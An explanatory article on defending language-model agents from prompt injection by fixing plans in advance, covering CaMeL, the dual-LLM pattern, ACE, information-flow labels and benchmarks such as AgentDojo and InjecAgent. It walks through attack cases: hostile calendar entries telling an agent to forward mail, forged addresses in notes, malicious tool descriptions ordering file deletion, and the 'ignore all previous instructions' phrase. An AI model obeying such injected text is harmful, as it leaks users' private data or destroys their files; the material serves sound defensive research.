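# Turning a User's Request into an Explicit Plan to Protect Language-Model Agents from Untrusted Content

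## How a user's request and untrusted text reach an agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. The model only turns text into more text. When its output contains a call to read a calendar or send an email, the program runs that call and returns the result to the model. People use agents to answer mail, book travel, pay bills and write code. For these tasks, an agent reads a lot of text that the user did not write, such as incoming messages, web pages and shared documents, and some of it may come from people who want the agent to do something other than what the user asked.

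In one family of defences, the agent turns the user's request into an explicit plan, a record of the steps it may take, in a form that ordinary software can read and enforce. The software then limits the effect of anything the agent reads later. This section first describes an agent without a plan, to show what a plan protects.

### The reactive loop

In the usual design the model picks one action at a time. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted a model to alternate between actions and short written thoughts. At step t the agent holds a context

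cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation (a search result, a web page, an error message) and each a is an action the agent has taken. The model chooses the next action from a probability distribution π(aₜ | cₜ), which depends on everything in the context. A thought changes nothing in the outside world. The program appends it to the context, where it can inform later steps. An agent that chooses each action after reading the result of the last one is a reactive agent.

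The loop lets an agent change course when something unexpected happens. On ALFWorld, a text-based game, the method beat agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points, with only one or two worked examples in the prompt. But the agent's success also depends on what it reads, even when nobody is attacking it. In a hand-labelled sample of failed runs on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, Yao and colleagues traced 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful.

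Agents built on current tool-calling models run the same loop but give the conversation more structure. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the request, "assistant" for the model's own output and "tool" for results. Before every query to the model, the program joins the whole list into a single string.

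*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example request "send today's schedule to my boss". The assistant can read a calendar and a mailbox and can send email. The model first outputs a call to read today's calendar, and the program runs it. Suppose the result contains a team meeting, a lunch and a stranger's invitation, with an instruction in its description field to forward the newest message in the inbox to an outside address before sending the schedule. The program appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The model could plausibly email the boss next. It could also plausibly forward the inbox message, since the context now contains a clear instruction to do so.

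Nothing in that string determines whose words have authority, because the separators developers put between messages are part of the same sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) as everything else. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to this missing separation of privilege, which allows untrusted text to imitate trusted text. Training often teaches a model to give the user's message more weight, but this is only a tendency of the model, and no separate component enforces it.

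### Prompt injection and the attacker's reach

A prompt injection is text in untrusted content that a model treats as an instruction. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than the user or the operator may have written. Even a calendar full of the user's own appointments is untrusted if strangers can add invitations to it. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025), *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes both attacks to mixing trusted and untrusted content in one context.

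Security researchers state such assumptions in a threat model, an account of what the attacker can and cannot do. Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of certain tool calls. They treat the user's messages, the model, the system message and the tool descriptions as trustworthy. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, likewise assume trusted prompts and a partly compromised environment. But tool descriptions and user messages are not always trustworthy. Users sometimes install tools with hostile descriptions, a case that the ACE system addresses, and paste text from web pages into their requests. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, a plan made from a request that contains malicious instructions offers no protection against those instructions.

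The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The calendar assistant's mailbox alone provides all three. Removing one reduces the danger, though perhaps by less than hoped. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a conference in June 2026 that attacks have worked with only two present, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

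### Added actions and altered values

An attacker who controls the calendar entry can target the agent's control flow (which actions run, in what order and under what conditions) or its data flow (which values reach which actions). In the running example, the control flow is a calendar read followed by one email. The data flow puts the calendar's contents in the body of the email and the boss's address in the recipient field.

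The instruction to forward an inbox message attacks the control flow because it adds an action the user never requested. A less conspicuous attack could use a calendar entry that lists a false meeting at three o'clock or persuades the model to leave a real meeting out of the summary. The agent would then make the same calls as it would without the attack, but the schedule it sent to the boss would be false.

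Control-flow integrity means that untrusted content cannot add actions or branches to the plan. An agent can achieve it by committing to read the calendar and send the email before it opens the calendar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that a hostile calendar entry then cannot inject new instructions, but it can still change the body of the email arbitrarily.

Whether that is tolerable depends on where the altered value ends up. A wrong line in a schedule may cause a missed meeting, but a wrong recipient could send the whole schedule to a stranger. The user said only "my boss", so the address has to come from another source. If the software takes it from a contact list that only the user can edit, the attacker can't change it. If the agent infers it from the calendar, say from the organiser of a weekly one-to-one, a forged entry could change the recipient while leaving the control flow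 intact.

### Labels for trust and confidentiality

A program can track such dependencies by attaching labels to data. A trust label (called an "integrity label" in the technical literature) records whether untrusted people may have influenced a piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may see it. In the simplest scheme, the trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is either "public" or "secret".

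When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label. Combining trusted and untrusted text gives untrusted text, and combining public and secret text gives secret text. The same rule applies to labels that list individual users. In an example from Costa and colleagues, users A, B and C may read one file and users B, C and D may read another, so only B and C may read a text that draws on both. A trust label lists the users who could have influenced the data, so the label for combined data includes everyone on either list. If A, B and C could have written to one file and B, C and D to the other, any of the four may have influenced the result.

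Once data is labeled, ordinary software can check an action before it runs. One possible rule is that an action with consequences must depend only on trusted data. Another is that everyone who would receive a piece of data must be among its permitted readers. Suppose only the user and the boss may read the calendar and the mailbox. An email that forwards an inbox message to a stranger then breaks both rules. The reader rule alone would keep private data from people who should not have it, but it would leave the agent open to injection. A hostile entry could still make the agent delete tomorrow's appointments, for example.

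In a reactive agent, the legitimate email to the boss also breaks the trust rule, because the model had already read the calendar when it proposed the email. Software cannot determine exactly which words in a context produced a given output, so the cautious approach is to give the output the most restrictive label found anywhere in the context. This makes the email call untrusted, so strict labels on a plain reactive loop block the user's task along with the attack. A designer can avoid this by fixing the actions before the agent reads anything untrusted, or by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. A third option is endorsement, which means deliberately treating a piece of untrusted data as trusted, usually after restricting the forms it can take, for example to a yes or a no.

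### Why not train the model to resist?

These safeguards would be unnecessary if models reliably ignored instructions in untrusted text. Xiang and colleagues group agent defences by where they intervene. Model-level defences train the model to resist attacks or look for signs of them in its internal activity. Text-level defences strengthen prompts and filter the model's inputs and outputs. System-level defences, which include plans and labels, constrain the agent's actions from outside the model.

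Many published model-level defences have failed under adaptive testing, in which attackers study a particular defence and revise their text until the attack succeeds. Good results on a fixed list of attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence works. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to find effective wording, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on attacks that follow hand-written templates. Willison argues that a filter said to catch 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. In June 2026, Fogel judged the problem still unsolved at the level of architecture, because models cannot reliably enforce privilege boundaries within the token sequence.

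### What the test sets measure

Papers on agent defences mostly report utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes, and attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Both numbers depend heavily on the test set.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most popular benchmark, simulates office, Slack, travel and banking environments. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Code checks the state of the environment afterwards to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved, because a language model acting as judge might fall for the same injection as the agent. The benchmark measures utility without an attack, utility under attack (the agent must finish the user's task with no harmful side effects) and the rate at which attackers reach their specific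 goal. At its release, the best models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak ones failed at the attacker's task too.

AgentDojo probably overstates how well fixed plans work. Xiang and colleagues cite a count in which only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions mid-task, and they object that defences face the same static attack texts every time. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add adaptive attacks, so part of this criticism applies to how researchers have used the framework.

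*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 simulated cases. Each case starts after a tool has returned a poisoned result, and the attack succeeds if the agent then makes the harmful call. For data theft, the agent must both fetch the data and send it out. A GPT-4 agent prompted in the ReAct style followed the attacker's instructions 24% of the time, and 47% when the injected text also included an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The attack success rate does not measure whether the agent would have finished the user's job. An agent with a fixed plan could score close to zero simply because its plan does not include the harmful tool.

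*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on working websites, using clones of GitLab, a site for sharing code, and of the forum Reddit. The attacker can only do what an ordinary visitor can, such as post a comment or open an issue, and pursues goals like adding an access key to the user's project. Agents started to follow the attacker in 16 to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to agents not yet being capable enough to carry the attack through, so more capable agents may well complete more attacks.

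OSWorld and WebArena Verified contain no attacker, and papers use them to measure how much a defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *OSWorld* (2024) offers 369 tasks on real operating systems, many of them involving several applications, with scripts that check the outcome. *WebArena Verified* is a repaired edition of an older set of 812 tasks on self-hosted shopping sites, forums and similar applications. Its makers audited every task, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced loose text matching with deterministic checks. Papers that name this benchmark may not have run the same test. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789 of the tasks, because a Wikipedia corpus would not download, while *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) keeps 581 and changes some of the checks.

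Some utility figures also allow several attempts. The metric pass@k counts a task as done if any of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates it by running each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c runs that succeed. The estimate for one task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random all failed. A problem that a model solves 17% of the time on a single try comes out at about 84% for k = 10. For code this can be a fair measure, since a programmer can run the tests and keep the version that passes. An assistant that emails the boss gets no such choice, because each failed attempt may already have sent something.

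Repeated attempts also help attackers. An injection that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. One of AgentDojo's optional measures similarly counts a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds.

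## An email assistant with a plan fixed in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three ways to write a plan for the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". In each, the planner, the model that writes the plan, decides where the email will go before it can read anything in the calendar. The three differ in what handles the calendar's text afterwards and in how complicated a request they can express.

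### A fixed list of tool calls

The simplest plan is a list of calls, a pattern known as plan-then-execute:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The planner writes both calls, including John's address, and leaves the body of the email blank. The software runs the first call and returns the calendar to the model, which writes the body. The software then sends the email. A stranger's invitation may still contain an instruction to forward the inbox, but the plan has no call that would do so.

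But the model that fills in the blank has read the hostile entry, so the entry still controls the body of the email. The entry can add a false meeting, and it can also make the model hide private data in the message as non-printing characters, which a computer stores but does not display.

The more of each call the list fixes, the more protection it gives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits only to using the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. An injection could still make the assistant find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

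### Results the planner never sees

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, so it is the planner. A quarantined model reads untrusted content, has no tools and can only return values. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, sits between them. It stores each result under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the planner only the name. The schedule request would then run as follows:

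1. The planner asks for today's calendar. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to format $VAR1 as a schedule. The controller replaces the name with the calendar's text, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The planner asks to email $VAR2 to John's address. The controller replaces the name with the schedule and sends the message.

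The planner receives neither the calendar nor the schedule. It can even choose its actions one at a time, as a reactive agent does, because after each step it receives only confirmation that the step has finished. Willison allows one exception, for answers that software can check against a fixed set. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of five categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is one of the five and pass it to the planner.

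A malicious calendar entry can now mislead only the quarantined model. It can still change the body of the email, but it can leak only what the controller gave that model, which here is the calendar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the body could also carry a new injection to a coworker. If John's own assistant reads his mail, it would receive that text as untrusted content.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo the protection. An attacker can also trick the user into leaking private data. A summary might contain a link with that data encoded in its address, or a request to copy some text and paste it into the attacker's website. Software can restrict the links, but it has less control over what a user copies.

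### A short program

In the third form, code-then-execute, the planner writes a program:

```
events = calendar.read(today)
schedule = quarantined_model("list these events by time", events)
email.write(schedule, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The planner finishes the program before any of it runs, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, then carries it out. The first line stores the calendar's text in `events`. In the second line, a quarantined model turns that text into a schedule, which the interpreter stores as `schedule`. The third line emails the schedule. Here too, a hostile calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't change anything else.

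A program can handle requests that a fixed list can't. One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples is "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week". The number of collaborators is unknown when the plan is written, so the planner cannot list the emails in advance, but it can write a loop that sends one to each person the search returns. This gives untrusted data a little more influence. A forged entry might add a name to the list and make the loop run once more, but it could not make the program do anything that the planner had not written.

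### When the address is in the meeting notes

So far John's address has come from the planner. Suppose the user asks instead, "Send today's schedule to John. His address is in the notes from our last meeting." The planner might write:

```
events = calendar.read(today)
schedule = quarantined_model("list these events by time", events)
notes = files.read("last meeting")
address = quarantined_model("find John's email address", notes)
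email.write(schedule, address)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes can replace John's address with their own. The quarantined model then returns the attacker's address, and the last line of the program sends the user's schedule to it. The program still runs exactly as written, with no extra calls or branches. Requiring the quarantined model to return a valid email address wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker's address is valid. The attacker doesn't need to write an instruction, since a false address in the notes is enough.

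Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. In their example, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name, so an attacker who controls the notes could choose which file leaves the company and who receives it.

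### How CaMeL checks each call

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", keeps the two models and the program and adds labels. The planner writes the program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs it and records where each value came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the interpreter carries the record over. These records, called capabilities, serve as the trust and confidentiality labels introduced earlier.

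The labels can be fine-grained. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, gives the example of a calendar event. The event's permitted readers depend on who the user is and who is invited, and its description may count as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function. The function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. For example, the policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source. In Willison's account of an email policy, the assistant may send a message without asking the user only if the recipient's address is trusted.

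In the request that relies on meeting notes, the notes are untrusted because other people can edit them, and so is the address taken from them. When the program reaches the last line, the policy stops the email or asks the user to approve it. A policy can also refuse to email private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes.

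The false three o'clock meeting still reaches John, because his address is trusted and the email policy checks only the recipient. A stricter policy could also require the body to be trusted, but it would block every schedule that included an invitation from someone else.

CaMeL's protection also depends on the interpreter tracking every influence on a value, but the interpreter misses some. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases where a value kept a harmless label even though secret or untrusted data had affected it.

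CaMeL has another gap when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The coordinator's planner never received the planted instruction, which is how CaMeL is meant to work. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user. That planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

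Their remedy splits each message that one agent sends another into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and a set of named values that the receiving planner cannot see. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL. The rate fell to 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and to zero with the split messages.

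### What plans and policies each contribute

Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking tasks to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the policies. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or a file that a plan for the user's task would never include. For example, a plan for summarizing recent transactions includes no payment. In the other 47 pairs, the attacker could succeed through calls that the plan already contains, so the plan alone can't guarantee that the attack will fail.

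They then ran CaMeL with and without its policies. Without policies, five injections succeeded across two models. In two of them, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner had written a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's text could determine which tool was called. With policies on, the attack failed in every run that finished.

With no attack present, CaMeL completed far fewer runs with the policies than without them. The number fell from 32 of 48 to 18 on GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 on MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues conclude that CaMeL's restrictions make many of the banking tasks impossible.

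Few attacks got past CaMeL in other tests either. In *SecureClaw* (2026), researchers ran an adapted version of CaMeL on all 629 of AgentDojo's security cases, and no attack succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier results in which one attack in 963 trials succeeded with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Garby and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper counted two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, which CaMeL's developers consider outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which triggered the benchmark's text matching.

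Sources agree much less about utility. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo. In the *SecureClaw* test, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49.

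CaMeL's performance seems to depend heavily on how well the planner writes programs. In the results that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* reproduces, CaMeL completed 74.3% of travel tasks with o4-mini-high and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low scores in *SecureClaw* and *The LLMbda Calculus* also call for some caution, since both papers compare CaMeL with their own systems. Even so, "comparable" looks too generous a description of CaMeL's performance with the policies on.

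### Policies, model calls and inflexible plans

Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, a burden its developers acknowledge in a passage that Willison quotes. To imitate CaMeL on AgentDojo's four simulated environments, Nikolaou and colleagues had to match 28 policies for tools with side effects, plus the rules for labelling the output of 46 other functions. A large company might have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller expect that many tools to lead to duplicated and inconsistent rules.

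A policy can pass difficult cases to the user, but people who see many approval requests tend to say yes to all of them. In the meeting notes example, if the assistant asks whether to send the schedule to an address that looks similar to John's, a tired user may well agree.

CaMeL can also refuse a call late, because it checks each call only when the program reaches it, after earlier calls have taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues imagine a security team's agent that spends a long time investigating an alert and then cannot disconnect the affected computer, because its plan never included a step to get approval. *CaMeLoT* therefore checks what it can before the program starts. CaMeLoT and CaMeL both blocked 17 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks even when there was no attack.

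The extra model calls make the agent slower and more expensive. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. A cheaper model could do some of this work, since extracting an address from notes is easier than writing a program. If the quarantined model ran on the user's computer, the company hosting the planner would never see the user's files.

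The hardest drawback to remove comes from planning before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured its effect by running CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners may reduce the loss.

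Most failures arose because the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result. If the meeting notes show that John has left the company, a reactive agent can look up his successor, but a program can do so only if the planner planned for that possibility. Some programs also used the wrong data. When an agent could not find readings for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned readings for a similar machine or a nearby period, and the program did not detect the substitution. The planner also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add the format to every tool description.

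How much an agent loses by fixing its plan in advance depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. They expect a larger loss for an agent that answers questions from a database, since it can no longer check whether a query's results are sufficient. Graphical interfaces are harder still, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) attributes most of the token use there to the long plans needed to cover what might appear on the screen. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a web page instructs, the planner can plan almost nothing in advance, because the steps are in untrusted text.

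### Use in released products

There is little sign that the main agent products had adopted these designs by late 2026. A practitioner at the security company Sophos wrote in SC World, some time after April 2026, that no mainstream agent product used CaMeL or the two-model pattern, listing Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The practitioner also knew of no version of CaMeL ready for production use. This is an outsider's assessment, so it does not rule out unpublished or partial use in these products. Among smaller vendors, Archestra discusses the two-model pattern on its blog in connection with its own agent product, but this is weak evidence that customers are running it.

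According to the Sophos practitioner, most agent products offer a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections an agent can reach. Users often have to turn it on themselves, as in Claude Code. A sandbox can contain some of the damage from an injection, but it does not stop an agent from misusing the tools its job requires. An assistant with permission to send email could still send the schedule to the address the attacker put in the notes.

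## ACE: planning without seeing the installed apps

CaMeL's planner never sees the meeting notes, but it reads the descriptions of the tools it can use, so whoever wrote a description can influence the plan. The conference slides *ACE* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a file. The agent has three tools installed, for files, email and arithmetic, and the arithmetic tool's description contains an instruction to delete all files. Although the request involves no arithmetic, the planner reads all three descriptions before it chooses an action, and it uses the file tool to delete everything.

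The paper behind those slides, also titled *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), proposes a planner that works from the user's request alone. ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, the system's three phases. The paper calls third-party tools "apps". Each app has a plain-language description, a formal schema of its inputs and outputs, and code. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker may control all three.

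*MCP-DPT* (2026) classifies attacks on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Attacks through tool descriptions include hidden instructions, boasts such as "most accurate" that make an agent favour one tool, and names that imitate a trusted tool's. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, tested hidden instructions on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent. They altered the descriptions of about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents rarely use, to make the agent misuse sensitive tools such as the one that sends money. Five existing defences reduced the attack success rate but left it fairly high.

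### Earlier designs that trusted the descriptions

Two earlier systems separated planning from untrusted data but let the planner read app descriptions. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) introduced f-Secure, in which a planner writes structured steps from trusted inputs and a rule-based executor carries them out. A monitor uses labels to keep untrusted results away from the planner. But f-Secure trusts app descriptions and schemas, so a malicious description or schema reaches the planner directly.

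*IsolateGPT* (2024) runs each third-party app in its own isolated environment and sends all communication through a central hub. One model in the hub reads the app descriptions and decides which apps may take part. A second model reads each app's output before choosing the next app. Li and colleagues attacked the public version of IsolateGPT and found weaknesses in both steps that let a malicious app keep a competitor out of the plan, end a task early or change what the user was told about another app's result. IsolateGPT also relies on the user to control what apps may do, which leads to the same approval fatigue as CaMeL's policies.

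### A plan for imagined apps

ACE first gives the user's request to a model that invents the apps the task would need. If the user asks for a summary of "file.txt", the model invents one app that loads a document and another that summarizes text. These abstract apps have names, descriptions, and defined inputs and outputs, but no code. A second call to a model then writes an abstract plan that uses them. Without a line that displays the result, the plan is:

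```
def main():
    doc: str = DocumentLoader(filename="file.txt")
    res: str = TextSummarizer(text=doc)
    return res
```

The plan loads the document's text into `doc`, passes it to the summarizer and returns the summary. App developers can't influence this plan, because neither model call includes information about the installed apps. As with CaMeL, an injection in the document could still distort the summary.

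Abstract plans use a restricted form of Python. Each plan is a single function with no inputs, and every variable has a declared type, such as `str` for text. The plan can use `if` statements and loops, but a `for` loop can only count through a range of whole numbers, a `while` loop must depend on a single variable, and neither can contain `break`, the command that leaves a loop early. ACE also bans lists, dictionaries and other values that a program can change in place.

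These limits make it easier to check a plan without running it. To work out where private data could go, the checker must track which values influence each line, including those that determine whether the line runs. When a `while` loop depends on one variable, the checker can add that variable's label to everything the loop computes. A `break` inside an `if` statement would make the rest of the loop depend on a second condition, which the checker would also have to track. Mutable lists would also complicate tracking, because two variables can refer to the same list, so a change made through one affects the other.

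The language can still express fairly complicated requests. When asked whether Bob and Alice live in the same city, ACE with GPT-4.1 invented three database apps. Its plan looked up each person's ID, then their location, then the city, and compared the two cities with an ordinary `if` statement, so no model had to read the database results.

### Matching each app separately

ACE next replaces each abstract app with an installed one, which turns the abstract plan into a concrete plan. Software first discards installed apps whose descriptions differ too much in meaning from the abstract app's description. For each remaining app, a model checks whether it can do the abstract app's job. If it can, the model writes a short adapter that converts inputs and outputs between the two apps. For example, the abstract app may take a file name and a folder, while the installed app expects a single path.

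The model judges every pair separately, so one app's description cannot affect how the model judges another app. Suppose a taxi app's description contains an instruction to ignore a competing app. That text is not in the model's context when it judges the competitor, so the competitor can still match.

An app can still be matched by misdescribing itself, since the model reads an app's description when judging it. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) measured a related risk for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. A planner chose among five candidates for each query, and the most effective attack, a fake recommendation, made it pick the malicious skill 45.64% of the time. ACE does not compare candidates side by side, so its rate could be quite different. In the same experiment, checking what skills could actually do eliminated attacks in which a skill claimed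 to run only on the user's computer but asked for network access.

ACE may also select a malicious app that describes itself accurately and suits the task. On Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, ACE called an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. In one, the user asked about investing in a new sector, and ACE matched an abstract app for analysing market data to the attacker's market analysis tool. Li and colleagues do not count these calls as security violations, because the app suited the task and the injected text had not caused the call. But the agent still gave part of the user's task to an attacker.

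When several installed apps match, ACE compares the privileges each concrete plan needs, such as access to files or to the network, and prefers one plan over another only if its privileges are a strict subset of the other's. ACE would choose a document loader that needs only files over one that needs files and the network, and the chosen loader would have no direct way to send the document elsewhere. If one plan needs only files and another needs only the network, neither set contains the other, and ACE chooses at random. An attacker could request few privileges to improve an app's chances of being chosen, but the app would then have to run with only those privileges.

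### Checking labels before the plan runs

Before it runs a concrete plan, ACE checks where private data could go. In its examples, a label is a set of categories, such as medical, financial and personal. Each app has a clearance, which is the set of categories it may receive. An app may receive inputs x₁ to xₙ only if

L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ) ⊆ C(app),

where L is the label of an input and C is the app's clearance. In words, the clearance must include every category found in any of the inputs. The app's result then takes the label C(app), even if it contains nothing private, because the app may have had access to anything within its clearance.

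Suppose the planner writes this plan:

```
def main():
    data: str = load_bank_details()
    send_email(content=data)
```

ACE matches the first call to an app with clearance {financial} and the second to an email app with clearance {personal}. After the first call, `data` has the label {financial}. The second call would need {financial} to be a subset of {personal}, which it isn't, so ACE rejects the plan before either app runs. CaMeL would refuse the email only after loading the bank details. If the user has another email app with clearance for financial data, ACE can try that one. Otherwise, ACE stops with an error.

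Loops need more care, as another of ACE's examples shows:

```
a = ""
for i in range(4):
    network_send(a)
    a = load_bank_details()
```

The loop sends an empty string on its first pass, then loads the bank details and sends them on its second pass. A checker that went through the loop only once would miss the leak, so ACE repeats the analysis until the labels stop changing. By then, the label on `a` includes the financial category, and the call to `network_send` fails the check.

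The clearances in these examples apply to apps regardless of whom they can contact. If an email app is cleared for personal data, the check would let it send that data to any address, including the false one in the meeting notes. The same mathematics could also track trust, but someone would have to define trust labels for each source and app.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee the check's privacy protection, because Python's behaviour is too complex to analyse fully. They suggest using a language designed for the purpose, as *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) later did.

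### Running the plan in isolation

Once a plan passes the check, a trusted program called the orchestrator runs the plan and each app in separate containers, which restrict access to the rest of the computer. The process that runs the plan cannot open files or call apps directly. To call an app, it sends a request to the orchestrator, which starts the app with only the privileges it needs, passes on the inputs and returns the result. Apps cannot communicate with each other directly, and the orchestrator stops any app that uses too much time or computing power.

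The orchestrator also checks that each result has the type the plan specifies. If a fare app returns a paragraph of instructions instead of a number, the plan records an error for that app and continues with the next. No model reads the paragraph to decide what to do. But the check can't detect a false fare, because it still has the correct type. It also offers little protection when an app is supposed to return text, as the document loader is.

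### Results on InjecAgent

Li and colleagues adapted InjecAgent so that ACE had to plan from the user's request and then run the plan. ACE did not call the attacker's app in any of the 1,054 cases, with any combination of models they tried. They also tested StruQ, a defence that trains a model to distinguish instructions from data, and 7% of the attacks succeeded against its version of Mistral-7B.

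Any fixed plan should do well on this test. InjecAgent's attacks are in app outputs, not in descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about the feature that distinguishes ACE from CaMeL. The direct evidence on descriptions is a case study in which a malicious fare app failed to exclude its competitor, whichever model did the planning. The stronger argument for ACE is its design, because text that never enters the planner's context can't influence the planner.

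Utility varied much more. ACE passed a case if it matched the expected app and the app ran without an error. The execution rate below covers only cases where matching succeeded.

| Models | Matching | Execution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o for planning, o3-mini for matching | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o for both | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
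| Qwen-2.5-72B for both | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |

Claude failed mostly at the matching stage, while Qwen matched apps well but often failed to run them. These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may understate how well ACE could perform with current ones. The set-up also seems to matter a lot. In an earlier round of tests, the pair of models scored 75.2% (82.1% for matching and 91.7% for execution), and single models scored between 47.2% and 67.8%. GPT-4o scored lowest in that round, at 47.2%, but later reached 83.6%.

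These figures are also a generous measure of utility, because the simulated apps do very little and nobody checked whether their outputs answered the user's question.

A LangChain benchmark is a better test because it compares the final answer and the state of the simulated environment with the correct ones. In the first part, the agent types a word by calling a single tool with each letter. In the second, it has 26 tools, one per letter. In the third, it uses 17 tools to answer questions from a database. ACE with GPT-4.1 scored 95%, 80% and 85.7% on the three parts, respectively. The pair that did best on InjecAgent scored only 66.7% on the database questions.

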